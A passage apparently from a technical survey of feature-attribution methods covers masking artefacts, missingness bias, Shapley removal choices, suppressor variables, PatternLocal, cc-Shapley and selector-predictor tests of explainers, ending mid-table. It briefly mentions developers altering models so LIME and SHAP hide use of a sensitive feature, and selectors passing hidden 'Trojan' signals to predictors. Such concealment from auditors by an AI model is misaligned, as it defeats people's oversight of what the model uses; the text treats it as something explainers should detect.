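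### Replacing words with other words

One way around the problem is to replace words so that the text stays complete but its meaning changes. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", replacing "horrible" with "amazing", "good" or "bad" leaves the smell score at −0.3. Changing "Tastes" to "Appearance" also leaves it at −0.3, because "horrible" then describes the appearance. The smell score therefore does not depend on the opinion about taste.

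The beer review, by contrast, scores 1 with an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste. Changing the smell from good to bad lowers the score to 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and then changing the taste from bad to good returns it to 1. The two substitutions offset each other as two removals would, but every version is a complete review that someone could have written.

The result depends on the choice of substitutes. If a tester starts with the taste and changes "bad" to "good", the total rises to 2.2, which the model clips to 1, so the change appears to have no effect. Changing "Tastes" to "Simply" causes the opposite problem. "Simply horrible, peculiar smell" scores −1, which is correct because "horrible" now describes the smell. A good substitute keeps the role of the word it replaces. We know from the printed rules that "Tastes" names an aspect, but a trained network comes with no such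 list of roles.

Substitution also shows how much the Shapley values in this example depend on the masked texts. After "horrible" is replaced with "amazing", masking "Tastes" gives a smell score of 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. Under the paper's printed rules, the Shapley value of "Tastes" then moves from +0.26 to −0.33, and the value of "smell" from −0.29 to +0.02. The paper instead gives +0.02 for "Tastes" and −0.10 for "smell". Those figures fit a masked score of −0.7, so they probably contain a sign error. With either set of figures, changing the opinion about taste changes the explanation of the smell score, even though that score stays at −0.3.

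### What the model receives in place of a feature

Several methods can remove a feature, and each can create its own artefacts. The middle column of the table shows the smell model's output when "Tastes" is removed.

| Way of removing | Smell score without "Tastes" | Possible artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | −1 | Its neighbours move together, and the text may become ungrammatical |
| Insert a mask or unknown-word token | −1 | The model may never have learned what the token means |
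| Insert a vector of zeros | −1 | The vector may correspond to no word |
| Hide the word from the network's attention | −1 | The model may never have met such a gap |
| Insert an average value | Does not apply to words | The average may be an impossible value, or act as a signal |
| Insert a random value from the data | Usually −1 | The value may contradict the rest of the input |
| Generate text that fits the context | Between −1 and −0.3 | The new text brings its own content |

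*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) illustrates the damage from deletion with "This movie is great", which becomes "This movie great" without "is". Deletion also brings the missing word's neighbours closer together. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), a transformer's attention between the two neighbours of "is" rose to 0.12 when "is" was deleted, but only to 0.08 when an unknown-word token replaced it. In the smell review, deleting "peculiar" would leave "horrible" directly between "Tastes" and "smell". If punctuation doesn't count, "horrible" would then be equally close to both aspects and have no nearest one.

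Hiding a word from the attention mechanism avoids this shift. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the word in the sequence but blocks every position from attending to it. The other words keep their positions, and the text does not have to be split again into tokens, the units that a language model reads.

Zeros and averages have a different weakness, because a model can learn to treat them as information. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies this in selector-predictor models, where one part picks features and another predicts from them. Suppose a café's profit depends on the sales of some drinks on warm days and others on cold days. The selector could replace the temperature with 0 on every warm day, and the predictor could learn that 0 means "warm". The predictor would then use the temperature even though the selector marked it as unselected.

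*Hide&Seek* inserts random draws from each column's own values instead. A predictor can exploit these draws only by learning which combinations of values are unusual, and that is much harder than recognising a zero. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated columns. Draws that fit the other columns would rule out leakage completely, but they are difficult to produce accurately.

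For text, a language model can supply replacements that fit the context. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) masks a word and samples new ones from the model. The samples depend on the words that remain, so a preposition, for instance, limits which verbs can fill the gap before it. The replacement must also usually have a fixed length, even if a longer or shorter phrase would be more natural.

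Realistic replacements don't remove the artefact in the smell example. Filling the gap in "… horrible, peculiar smell" with "A", a natural choice, gives a fluent review with a smell score of −1. If a share q of the generated reviews names another aspect instead, the average score is −1 + 0.7q. If half do, the average is −0.65, so removing "Tastes" still seems to lower the score by 0.35. "A horrible, peculiar smell" is an ordinary phrase, and the model scores it correctly. The artefact arises because "horrible" now describes the smell instead of the taste, not because the input is unrealistic.

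### Missingness bias

Unrealistic input can also mislead a model directly. A convolutional network, the older standard design for image recognition, cannot accept an image with a hole in it, so testers often paint the missing part black. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave the convolutional network ResNet-50 photographs with small squares blacked out. Its answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first. With a quarter of the image gone, most of its new answers had little to do with the picture.

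Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They found much less of it in a vision transformer, which treats an image as a set of patches and can run without some of them. Its prediction usually stayed the same when patches were missing, and when it did change, the new prediction was related to the old one. The bias also affects explanations. When they ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours, the top-ranked regions for different colours agreed little more than randomly chosen regions would.

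Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the patient as healthy after the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They gave the model black patches instead of removing those patches from its input, so choosing this architecture does not by itself prevent the bias.

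A bias of this kind can produce a false cancelling pair. Suppose every black patch lowers the tumour score by 0.2, whatever it covers. The model ignores patch A, while patch B lowers the score by 0.4. Masking A changes the score by −0.2, and masking B changes it by 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2. Masking both changes it by 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. A and B look like a cancelling pair, although A has no influence on the original scan's score. The same bias would hide a patch that lowers the score by 0.2, because masking it would leave the score unchanged.

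For text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how improbable altered sentences are under a language model. They counted a sentence as out of distribution, or unlike the usual data, if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original film-review sentences. They tested two versions of the small model Gemma-2b, one they had trained further on the classification task and one trained to follow instructions. They used three attribution methods to choose which words to replace, so the table gives ranges.

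| Replacement | Out of distribution, task-trained model | Out of distribution, instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Erased word | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Word hidden from attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Generated text | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses mask tokens with large language models, assuming they cause no such problem. The figures for the instruction-trained Gemma suggest that this assumption needs checking for each model. Those figures measure only how probable the text looked, so they do not show how often a strange sentence led to a wrong answer.

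Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured accuracy instead. They randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from the inputs of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Any removal loses information, so only the differences between removal methods matter. Replacing words with mask tokens or hiding them reduced accuracy least. On film reviews, replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens did.

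Averaging over generated words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though generated text was the most normal input for the instruction-trained Gemma. These findings are compatible because a generated word can be fluent and still carry the wrong sentiment, which lowers accuracy. BERT also learned to fill in masked words during its original training, so a mask token is a much less unusual input for it than for that version of Gemma.

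### Training on masked inputs and correcting the outputs

A direct remedy is to include masked inputs in training. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each batch of training texts, with most of the words removed and the labels unchanged. This raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points over ordinary training, and the choice of removal method then hardly mattered. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Jain and colleagues likewise reduced the bias of ResNet-50 by removing half of the patches during training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also trains language models to support masking from the start.

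This training makes the model less erratic, but it does not restore the original meaning of a masked text. For example, a masked word followed by "horrible, peculiar smell" would come from some training reviews that began with "Tastes" and were labelled −0.3, and from others that began with "A" and were labelled −1. A model that minimises its average squared error learns the mean of these labels, which lies between the two, so it would still show a weaker version of the false cancellation. It is also a new model, so its explanations need not apply to the one already in use.

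Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its output. Their method, MCal, replaces the network's raw class scores z with Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the prediction on a masked input matches the class the network predicts for the complete input. This takes little computation and requires the raw scores but not the network's weights. Separate corrections for different amounts of masking worked better than a single one.

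They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, texts and tables. Their measure of bias compares how often the model predicts each class before and after masking, with 0 meaning no shift. In one of the image tests, MCal reduced this bias from 0.170 to 0.009. It often did better than retraining the network, though retraining did better on the brain scans. Built-in support for missing values did not reliably help, and in XGBoost, a widely used method for tables, it made the bias worse on two datasets.

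These results are little help in judging any single cancellation. MCal's target counts every change of class after masking as a mistake, even if the masked feature really decided the class. Because the same W and b apply to all inputs, the correction mainly removes a general drift towards certain classes. The measure of bias can also miss changes to individual predictions. If two classes were equally common and masking swapped every prediction between them, the class frequencies would stay the same and the measured bias would be 0.

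### All inputs or only realistic ones

Some would reject the word "artefact" altogether, because the smell model does return −1 when "Tastes" is missing, and a correct description of the model has to include that. Hase and colleagues accept this argument. They write that when a given trained model's confidence drops after a replacement, it is clearly because the features changed. Training on such inputs might have changed the answer, but it would also have produced a different model.

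Hase and colleagues nevertheless want to avoid unusual inputs, because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. They imagine BERT trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training. The word's score is f(word) − f(mask), and f(mask) depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings. They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys something other than what people think it does.

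This argument applies to inputs the model has learned nothing about, so it does not settle the smell example, where the altered text is ordinary and the model handles it as designed. A defender of the Shapley values could say that +0.26 for "Tastes" is right, because without that word, "horrible" would count against the smell. That is true of the model as a function, but a reader of the scores would probably conclude that the taste had improved the smell rating.

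Researchers who work on Shapley values have a similar dispute over tabular data. They disagree about two options from the first section, replacing missing values regardless of the remaining features (interventional removal) or only with values that fit them (conditional removal). Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional removal for almost all purposes, because conditional removal treats correlation as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management, arguing that interventional removal runs the model on combinations that never occur and can give strongly correlated features implausibly large scores.

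*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes serious problems with both approaches. Conditional removal can give credit to a feature that does not appear in the model's formula. It also requires estimating the dependence between features, as mentioned in the first section, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this requirement as a disadvantage. Covert and colleagues still prefer conditional removal in principle, arguing that it is the only approach consistent with the standard rules of probability.

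The way features are removed can determine whether a cancellation exists. Suppose a model returns x₁ − x₂, and the two columns are always equal in the data. For the input (2, 2), the output is 0. With a fixed baseline of 0, removing the first column gives −2, removing the second gives +2, and removing both gives 0, so the columns form a cancelling pair. Conditional removal fills in values that keep the columns equal, so the output is 0 whichever columns are removed. A model that ignored both columns and always returned 0 would give the same results under conditional removal.

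*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a general version of this. If two models agree on all realistic inputs, conditional removal gives them the same subset values, even if they differ on unrealistic ones. Fixed baselines and random draws can give them different values. Conditional removal therefore cannot find a genuine cancellation between features that offset each other in all the data.

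An engineer would want to know about such a cancellation, because if the two columns came from two sensors and one failed, the output would no longer be 0. But a model's behaviour far from its data may be an accident of training, or even deliberate. Lin and colleagues point out that developers can alter a model so that LIME and SHAP do not reveal its use of a sensitive feature, and that conditional removal can expose some of these tricks.

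In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional Shapley values also credited body mass index, which the model did not use but which correlates with the other columns. That would mislead someone trying to change the model's output, though it could help an auditor check whether a model relies indirectly on an excluded feature.

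Two further experiments support different sides. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict whether borrowers would repay, then set each applicant's most important features to their average values. The predicted risk fell faster when they used interventional scores to choose the features. This result was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model those scores measure how much each feature's departure from its average changes the output. The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores identified more of the 40, because the model used only some genes from correlated groups and these scores spread credit across the groups.

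### What each check can settle

The simplest check is to repeat the test with several removal methods. If masking a patch in black changes the output but masking it in grey does not, the colour probably caused the change. Agreement between methods does not prove that a cancellation is genuine, though. In the smell example, deletion, mask tokens and zeros all give −1. A genuine cancellation can also showing up under only some methods, as in x₁ − x₂, where it is part of the formula but disappears under conditional removal. For comparing explanations, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises using the same kind of removal for all of them, because the results depend on which kind is used.

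Asking users which method helps them most doesn't settle the matter. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they represent a missing feature. No version was best on all the technical measures. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, none of the versions made decisions more accurate, although the explanations made participants more confident.

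Natural substitution handles artefacts like the one in the smell example better, because it leaves no gap for another word to fill. If the output changes after a good substitution, the model responds to the word's meaning. No change shows only that the substitutes the tester tried made no difference, perhaps because of clipping or because a redundant word had the same effect, as in the four-word rule. Reading each altered text also helps. A reader of "horrible, peculiar smell" can see that "horrible" now describes the smell, though a trained network may connect the words differently from a person.

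No test that uses only inputs and outputs can fully decide whether a cancellation is genuine. A second smell model could first attach every opinion in the review to the smell, then add a correction for opinions about other aspects. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it would compute −1 and then add 0.7. If the correction is always right, this model returns the same score as the original for every possible text, masked or complete, but only the second model has effects that cancel on the complete review. Someone who only wants to predict how the score responds to edits can ignore this difference.

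Telling the two kinds of cancellation apart requires looking at the intermediate steps, which is easy for printed rules and hard for a trained network. Switching off an internal unit can also give the later layers values they never received in training, just as masking a word can do to the whole model. Even an accurate trace has to be interpreted. In the third section's network for the four-word rule, the two units that detect praise really do offset each other, but this results from how the network computes an OR and doesn't show that the review contains conflicting evidence.

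## Features that matter only because they cancel noise

People can agree that a cancellation is real and still disagree about how to score the features in it. In the standard example, one feature measures a signal plus noise, and the other measures only that noise. A model that subtracts the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, even though the second feature is unrelated to the signal.

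Let the target y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is x₁ = y + noise, the second is x₂ = the same noise, and the model computes x₁ − x₂ = y, so it is always right. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of x₁ alone matches the target 69% of the time, and the sign of x₂ alone matches it 50% of the time. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction only by removing noise from another feature.

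*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A model that is also given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose the disease more accurately. A doctor who sees a high attribution score for sex may wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk.

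### What the explainers report

Suppose y = 1 and the noise is 2, so the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. Both features average 0, so removing one means setting it to this baseline. Removing x₁ lowers the output to −2 and removing x₂ raises it to 3, so their single-feature effects are 3 and −2. The Shapley values are also 3 and −2, because the model adds one contribution per feature. The two features do not form a cancelling group, since removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. Removing one feature at a time detects both here, and the dispute is about whether x₂ should get a score at all.

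The table adds a second input, with y = 1 and noise of −2. Each cell lists the scores of x₁ and x₂, in that order.

| Method | Input (3, 2) | Input (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1; −1 | 1; −1 |
| Single removal, baseline 0 | 3; −2 | −1; 2 |
| Shapley values, baseline 0 | 3; −2 | −1; 2 |
| Shapley values, conditional removal | 0.82; 0.18 | 0.38; 0.62 |
| Covariance with the output | 1; 0 | 1; 0 |

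On the second input, the noise seems to provide all the evidence for the correct answer, and x₁ seems to count against it. Conditional removal, which fills in values that fit the remaining features, doesn't solve the problem. Given only x₁ = −1, the expected target is −0.24. Knowing x₂ as well raises it to 1, and x₂ gets half of the increase.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive such results for a more general case, where the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model gives the suppressor x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times that of the informative feature x₁. With s₁ = 3, s₂ = 1 and c = 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude, so keeping only the features with the largest weights would not remove it.

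LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both common forms of SHAP all give x₂ a non-zero score when the noise is correlated. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, also change x₂. Pattern, the covariance method in the last row of the table, is one of the methods that give x₂ a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues proposed it in 2014. The methods that succeed use the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

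### Relevant to the target or to the output

A feature can be called "relevant" because it carries information about the target or because the model's output depends on it. Raskutti and colleagues make this distinction precise by defining several kinds of irrelevance, which they call nulls. The table applies their definitions to the example.

| Null | A feature is irrelevant if | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
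| Marginal | it carries no information about the target on its own | relevant | irrelevant |
| Conditional | it adds no information to the other features | relevant | relevant |
| Risk-based | the lowest achievable error is the same without it | relevant | relevant |
| Global functional | the model's output never depends on it | relevant | relevant |
| Causal | setting it to another value does not change the target | irrelevant | irrelevant |

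So "information about the target" is ambiguous, because x₂ provides none alone but adds some once x₁ is available. Changing either measurement would not affect the disease, as the last row shows, so neither change would work as a treatment.

Saying that the output depends on x₂ can mean two things. If the noise itself changes, both measurements change and the output stays the same, but if only the recorded value of x₂ changes, perhaps because a sensor fails, the output changes. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor, and they question what it means to say that the model "uses" it.

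This matters for fairness. Suppose x₂ is a protected attribute, such as sex, and the model exactly removes its influence from x₁. The predictions then satisfy demographic parity, which requires them to be statistically independent of the attribute. But two people with the same x₁ and different x₂ get different predictions, which violates the condition that Raskutti and colleagues associate with individual fairness. An auditor therefore can't tell from a large score for the attribute whether the model discriminates or corrects for a difference in measurement.

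Raskutti and colleagues also examine when a score of zero proves that a feature is irrelevant. It does not for causal Shapley values, which compute v(S) by setting the features in S from outside, because a feature's effects on different subsets can cancel in the average, as in the XNOR example. They describe this as a limit on what the score can prove. They know of no general condition in the causal Shapley literature that rules out such cancellation, and of no evidence there that it occurs often.

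Other averages have the same weakness. A partial dependence plot shows the average output for each value of one feature. If the output is the product of two independent features and one averages zero, the plot for the other is flat, even though the output depends on both. Raskutti and colleagues recommend checking whether averaging erases real effects in any method meant to find irrelevant features, though they do not consider averaging a defect in itself.

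### Suppressors as false positives

Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, a requirement called the statistical association property. By this standard, any importance assigned to a suppressor is a false positive. Their reason is that doctors checking whether a model relies on signs of disease, and scientists looking for new associations, both read a high score as evidence of a link to the target. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, and a reader may mistake age for a risk factor.

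They also object to judging explanations by how much the model's performance drops when the top-scoring features are removed. In the example above, replacing the suppressor x₂ with 0 lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 69%, so an explanation that gives x₂ a high score passes the test.

To measure how often methods credit suppressors, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, each with 1,000 images of eight by eight pixels. The class affects two blobs, at the top left and bottom left of the image. An unrelated random signal affects the top-left blob and a third blob at the top right. A linear classifier can use the top-right blob to remove this signal from the top-left one, even though nothing in the right half is associated with the class.

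Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a random class-related pixel above a random unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost perfect. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and Pattern and three related methods came close to 1. Some of the weaker methods scored the top-right blob, which contains no information about the class, much higher than the bottom-left blob, which contains only class information and noise.

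Pattern's success is unsurprising because it estimates the same associations that define the correct answer in this test. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two related methods, can also explain single images, but their explanations closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images. Wilming and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data dominate these explanations.

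### PatternLocal

Pattern was designed for linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend it to single predictions of other models. Their method, PatternLocal, works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear approximation to the model around the input, for example with LIME.
2. Apply this approximation to the training examples, giving more weight to those near the input.
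3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with the approximation's output, divided by the variance of that output plus a stabilizing constant.

They illustrate it with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a noise term d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of s₁s₂. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradients are 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor x₃ appears as important as x₁. The linear approximation is x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ plus a constant. The noise cancels, and the sum reduces to s₁ + 2s₂ plus the constant, so x₃ has no covariance with the sum and scores zero.

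This calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. But among examples very close to the input, the features are almost uncorrelated, so the covariance step returns nearly the original weights, including the suppressor's. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to capture the correlation that the noise creates between the features. In a simulation by Gjølbye and colleagues, the suppressor's average score was almost zero.

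Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on 64-by-64-pixel images in which the class determines the arrangement of simple shapes against a noisy background. PatternLocal outperformed other explainers on the two non-linear tasks, but two edge-detection filters that ignore the model did as well or better when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated. They tuned every method against known correct answers, which ordinary users don't have. PatternLocal also needs representative training data in which the same feature has a similar meaning across examples, as in medical scans taken from a standard angle.

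### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use causal knowledge to correct Shapley values. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The blood glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrates average 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 129 happens to leave the probability of diabetes at 15%. If the patient ate 110 units of carbohydrates, breakfast explains the reading and the probability falls below 0.1%. If the patient ate only 10 units, it rises to 99.8%.

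Conditional Shapley values therefore give the large breakfast a score of about −0.07 and the small one about +0.42, as if eating more protected against diabetes. The formula compares predictions with and without information about breakfast after observing the glucose reading. Martin and Haufe replace this observation with an intervention, written do(S), which sets the features in S to chosen values regardless of their usual causes. The contribution of feature j becomes

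E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The usual Shapley weights then average these contributions. If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, breakfast no longer provides information about diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. Glucose keeps a score that takes breakfast into account. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature scores zero whenever the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, implies that the feature is independent of the target.

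The data alone do not determine this graph, as the coin example from the first section shows. In that example, the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Suppose instead that the target and the second coin are independent, and that someone places the first coin heads up when exactly one of the two is 1, counting heads as 1. Both processes produce the same data, but in the new one the second coin only scrambles the target's effect on the first coin, so it is a suppressor. When the target is 1, cc-Shapley gives each coin ¼ in the original process. In the new process, it gives the first coin ¼ and the second coin 0.

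The original coins are also a problem for the statistical association property. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, so by this property neither can count as important, although together they determine the target. Martin and Haufe accept that associations of single features are not enough.

In an artificial diabetes dataset without breakfast, ordinary Shapley values gave a high body mass index a negative score, while cc-Shapley gave it the expected positive one. It also changed the scores of some proteins in a real dataset, where the task was to predict one protein's level from the levels of seven others. But cc-Shapley requires a known causal graph, and it does not scale to many features because it fits two models per feature for every subset of the other features. It also explains the target Y rather than the output of a particular trained model.

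### The case for reporting suppressors

A developer who wants to know what a model does needs an explanation that shows the suppressor. If the sensor for x₂ fails and returns 0, the output for the input (3, 2) jumps from 1 to 3. A developer relying on an explanation that gives x₂ a score of zero would not expect this jump. Chen and colleagues do not discuss suppressors, but they argue that most uses of explainable AI aim to explain the model itself. The interventional method they prefer for that purpose gives x₂ a score of −2. Sarpong and Commey also recommend interventional removal for debugging, because it shows how the prediction changes when a feature is set to its baseline.

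The covariance method can mislead when a model does not remove the noise. Take a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. With the same noise as before, the covariances with its output are 5 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The method therefore gives the suppressor a high score in the model that ignores it and zero in the model that depends on it. These scores correctly reflect whether the output contains noise, but they do not show which inputs the model uses.

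Haufe and colleagues accept that people need different explanations. A developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, while a regulator may want to know why it uses a protected attribute. No single explanation, they write, can answer both questions. Calling a score for x₂ a "false positive" therefore overstates the disagreement, because the score is false as a claim about x₂'s association with the target but true as a claim about the model's formula.

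### Salience

Attributions may also reflect how visually striking a feature is. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained one group of networks on images in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. For a second group, half the images of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. A third group was trained on images without watermarks.

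The first group learned to use the watermark. Its AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. If attributions mainly reflected information about the target, the watermark's attribution scores should have been much higher in this group than in the second.

Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark, and divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. In all three groups, this ratio was about 2 with a watermark and about 1 without. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two groups, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark scored as most important in the networks trained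 without watermarks.

Another experiment reversed the colour coding so that bright pixels had low numbers. The networks did about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave watermarked areas less importance than the same areas without a watermark. In a separate test with animals and vehicles, all methods except Deconvolution gave lightness more importance when an image was brightened, largely regardless of how the networks had been trained. This may be partly because several of these methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, so the size of the number directly affects the score.

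These results are strong evidence that a high score is not a reliable sign of information about the target. Clark and colleagues also argue that the scores do not primarily reflect the model's behaviour. The watermark experiment is weaker evidence for that claim, because an uninformative watermark can still affect the output. For example, the networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on unmarked images and 0.87 when half of the images were marked. A direct test would compare each watermark's score with how much the watermark changes the output.

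### What a benchmark has to declare

Benchmarks for attribution methods need a list of correct features. That list depends on what the benchmark tests, so a benchmark can penalize a method for correctly answering a different question. For x₁ − x₂, a benchmark that tests for association with the target would list only x₁ and penalize Shapley values for crediting x₂. One that tests for effect on the model's output would list both features and penalize Pattern for missing x₂.

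Raskutti and colleagues demonstrate the effect on ten artificial datasets by keeping each method's scores fixed and changing only the definition of irrelevance used to judge them. In one dataset, the formula averages pairs of almost identical features. Integrated gradients and permutation importance score both members of a pair highly, which is correct if every feature the formula uses counts as relevant. The lasso, a regression method that drops unneeded features, gives the second member zero. That is correct if a relevant feature must add something to the others, because the second member is redundant. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare methods only if the methods target the same kind of irrelevance.

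The choice also determines what evidence a benchmark needs. Data with known associations can show which features are unrelated to the target, but not which of the others a trained model uses. Wilming and colleagues allow for this with a second measure, which counts how many of the top-scoring pixels are class-related and is largely unaffected by class-related pixels with low scores. A benchmark can penalize an explainer for leaving out a feature the model uses only if its designers know which features the model uses.

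## Testing explainers against a model whose used features are partly known

We can know part of what a network uses if we build it so that some of the input never reaches the part that makes the prediction. Camburu and colleagues based a test of explainers on this idea in 2019, and Camburu named it SelPredVerif in her thesis the following year. They wanted to test explainers on a real network trained for a real task. Other researchers mostly used very simple models or artificial data, or assumed that an accurate network must reason sensibly. Camburu distrusted that assumption because networks often reach correct answers through accidental patterns in the data.

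### A network in two parts

In a selector-predictor model, the selector reads the whole text and picks some of the words. The predictor sees only those words and produces the output. Both parts learn together from the final ratings, so nobody has to label the important words.

Camburu and colleagues used a network that Lei and colleagues designed in 2016. Its selector gives each word a probability and picks every word whose probability is at least 0.5. Two penalties during training favour selections that contain few words and form connected phrases. Camburu and colleagues trained three copies of the network on about 100,000 beer reviews. One copy predicts the rating for appearance, one for aroma and one for palate, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

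The predictor never sees the unselected words, but those words can still affect the output by changing what the selector picks. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake and illustrate it with a model that follows these rules:

| Text contains | Selector picks | Predictor returns |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | 0.1 |
| "good" without either word | "good" | 0.8 |
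| none of these | nothing | 0.5 |

In "The movie was very good", the word "good" is essential, yet the selector leaves it out. Later work found that such signalling can be very simple. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, if the classes are free of noise and there are no more classes than features, a selector can pass on its own classification by picking a single feature. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) describes a predictor that only needs to check whether the selected text includes a "-".

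*This Reads Like That* (2023) reports that Jacovi and Goldberg call the resulting selections "Trojan explanations". They suggest a model that predicts from the full text, then builds up a selection until the selection alone gives the same prediction. The selection can no longer carry a hidden signal to the prediction, but it is only a sufficient subset, so it can leave out a group of features that cancel each other out.

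### The procedure

SelPredVerif has five steps:

1. Train a selector-predictor model.
2. Run the model on each review, and then on only the words it selected. Keep the review if the model selects all of those words again.
3. Remove each selected word in turn from the predictor's input. Mark the word as relevant if the score changes by at least 0.1.
4. Drop every review that has no marked word.
5. Have an explainer rank the words of the remaining reviews, and count how often it ranks an unselected word above a marked one.

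The re-run in the second step detects the handshake in the example because the model, given only "very", selects nothing and returns 0.5 instead of 1. The table shows how many reviews each filter removed and what was left.

| | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped after the re-run | 15.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% |
| Dropped for lack of a marked word (share of the rest) | 73.2% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
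| Reviews left | 20,508 | 7,621 | 16,494 |
| Selected words per review | 16.9 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Marked words per review | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Unselected words per review | 121 | 123 | 137 |

Only 12% to 23% of the reviews pass both filters. The re-run is stricter than it needs to be. Camburu noticed that the prediction often barely changed even when the model selected different words the second time, so comparing the two predictions instead would have kept more reviews, especially for aroma.

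### The results for LIME, KernelSHAP and L2X

Camburu and colleagues used three measures of error. The first is the share of reviews in which the explainer ranks an unselected word first. The second is the share in which at least one unselected word ranks above a marked word. The third is the average number of unselected words that rank above the lowest-ranked marked word.

| Aspect | Explainer | Top word unselected | At least one misranked word | Misranked words per review |
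|---|---|---|---|---|
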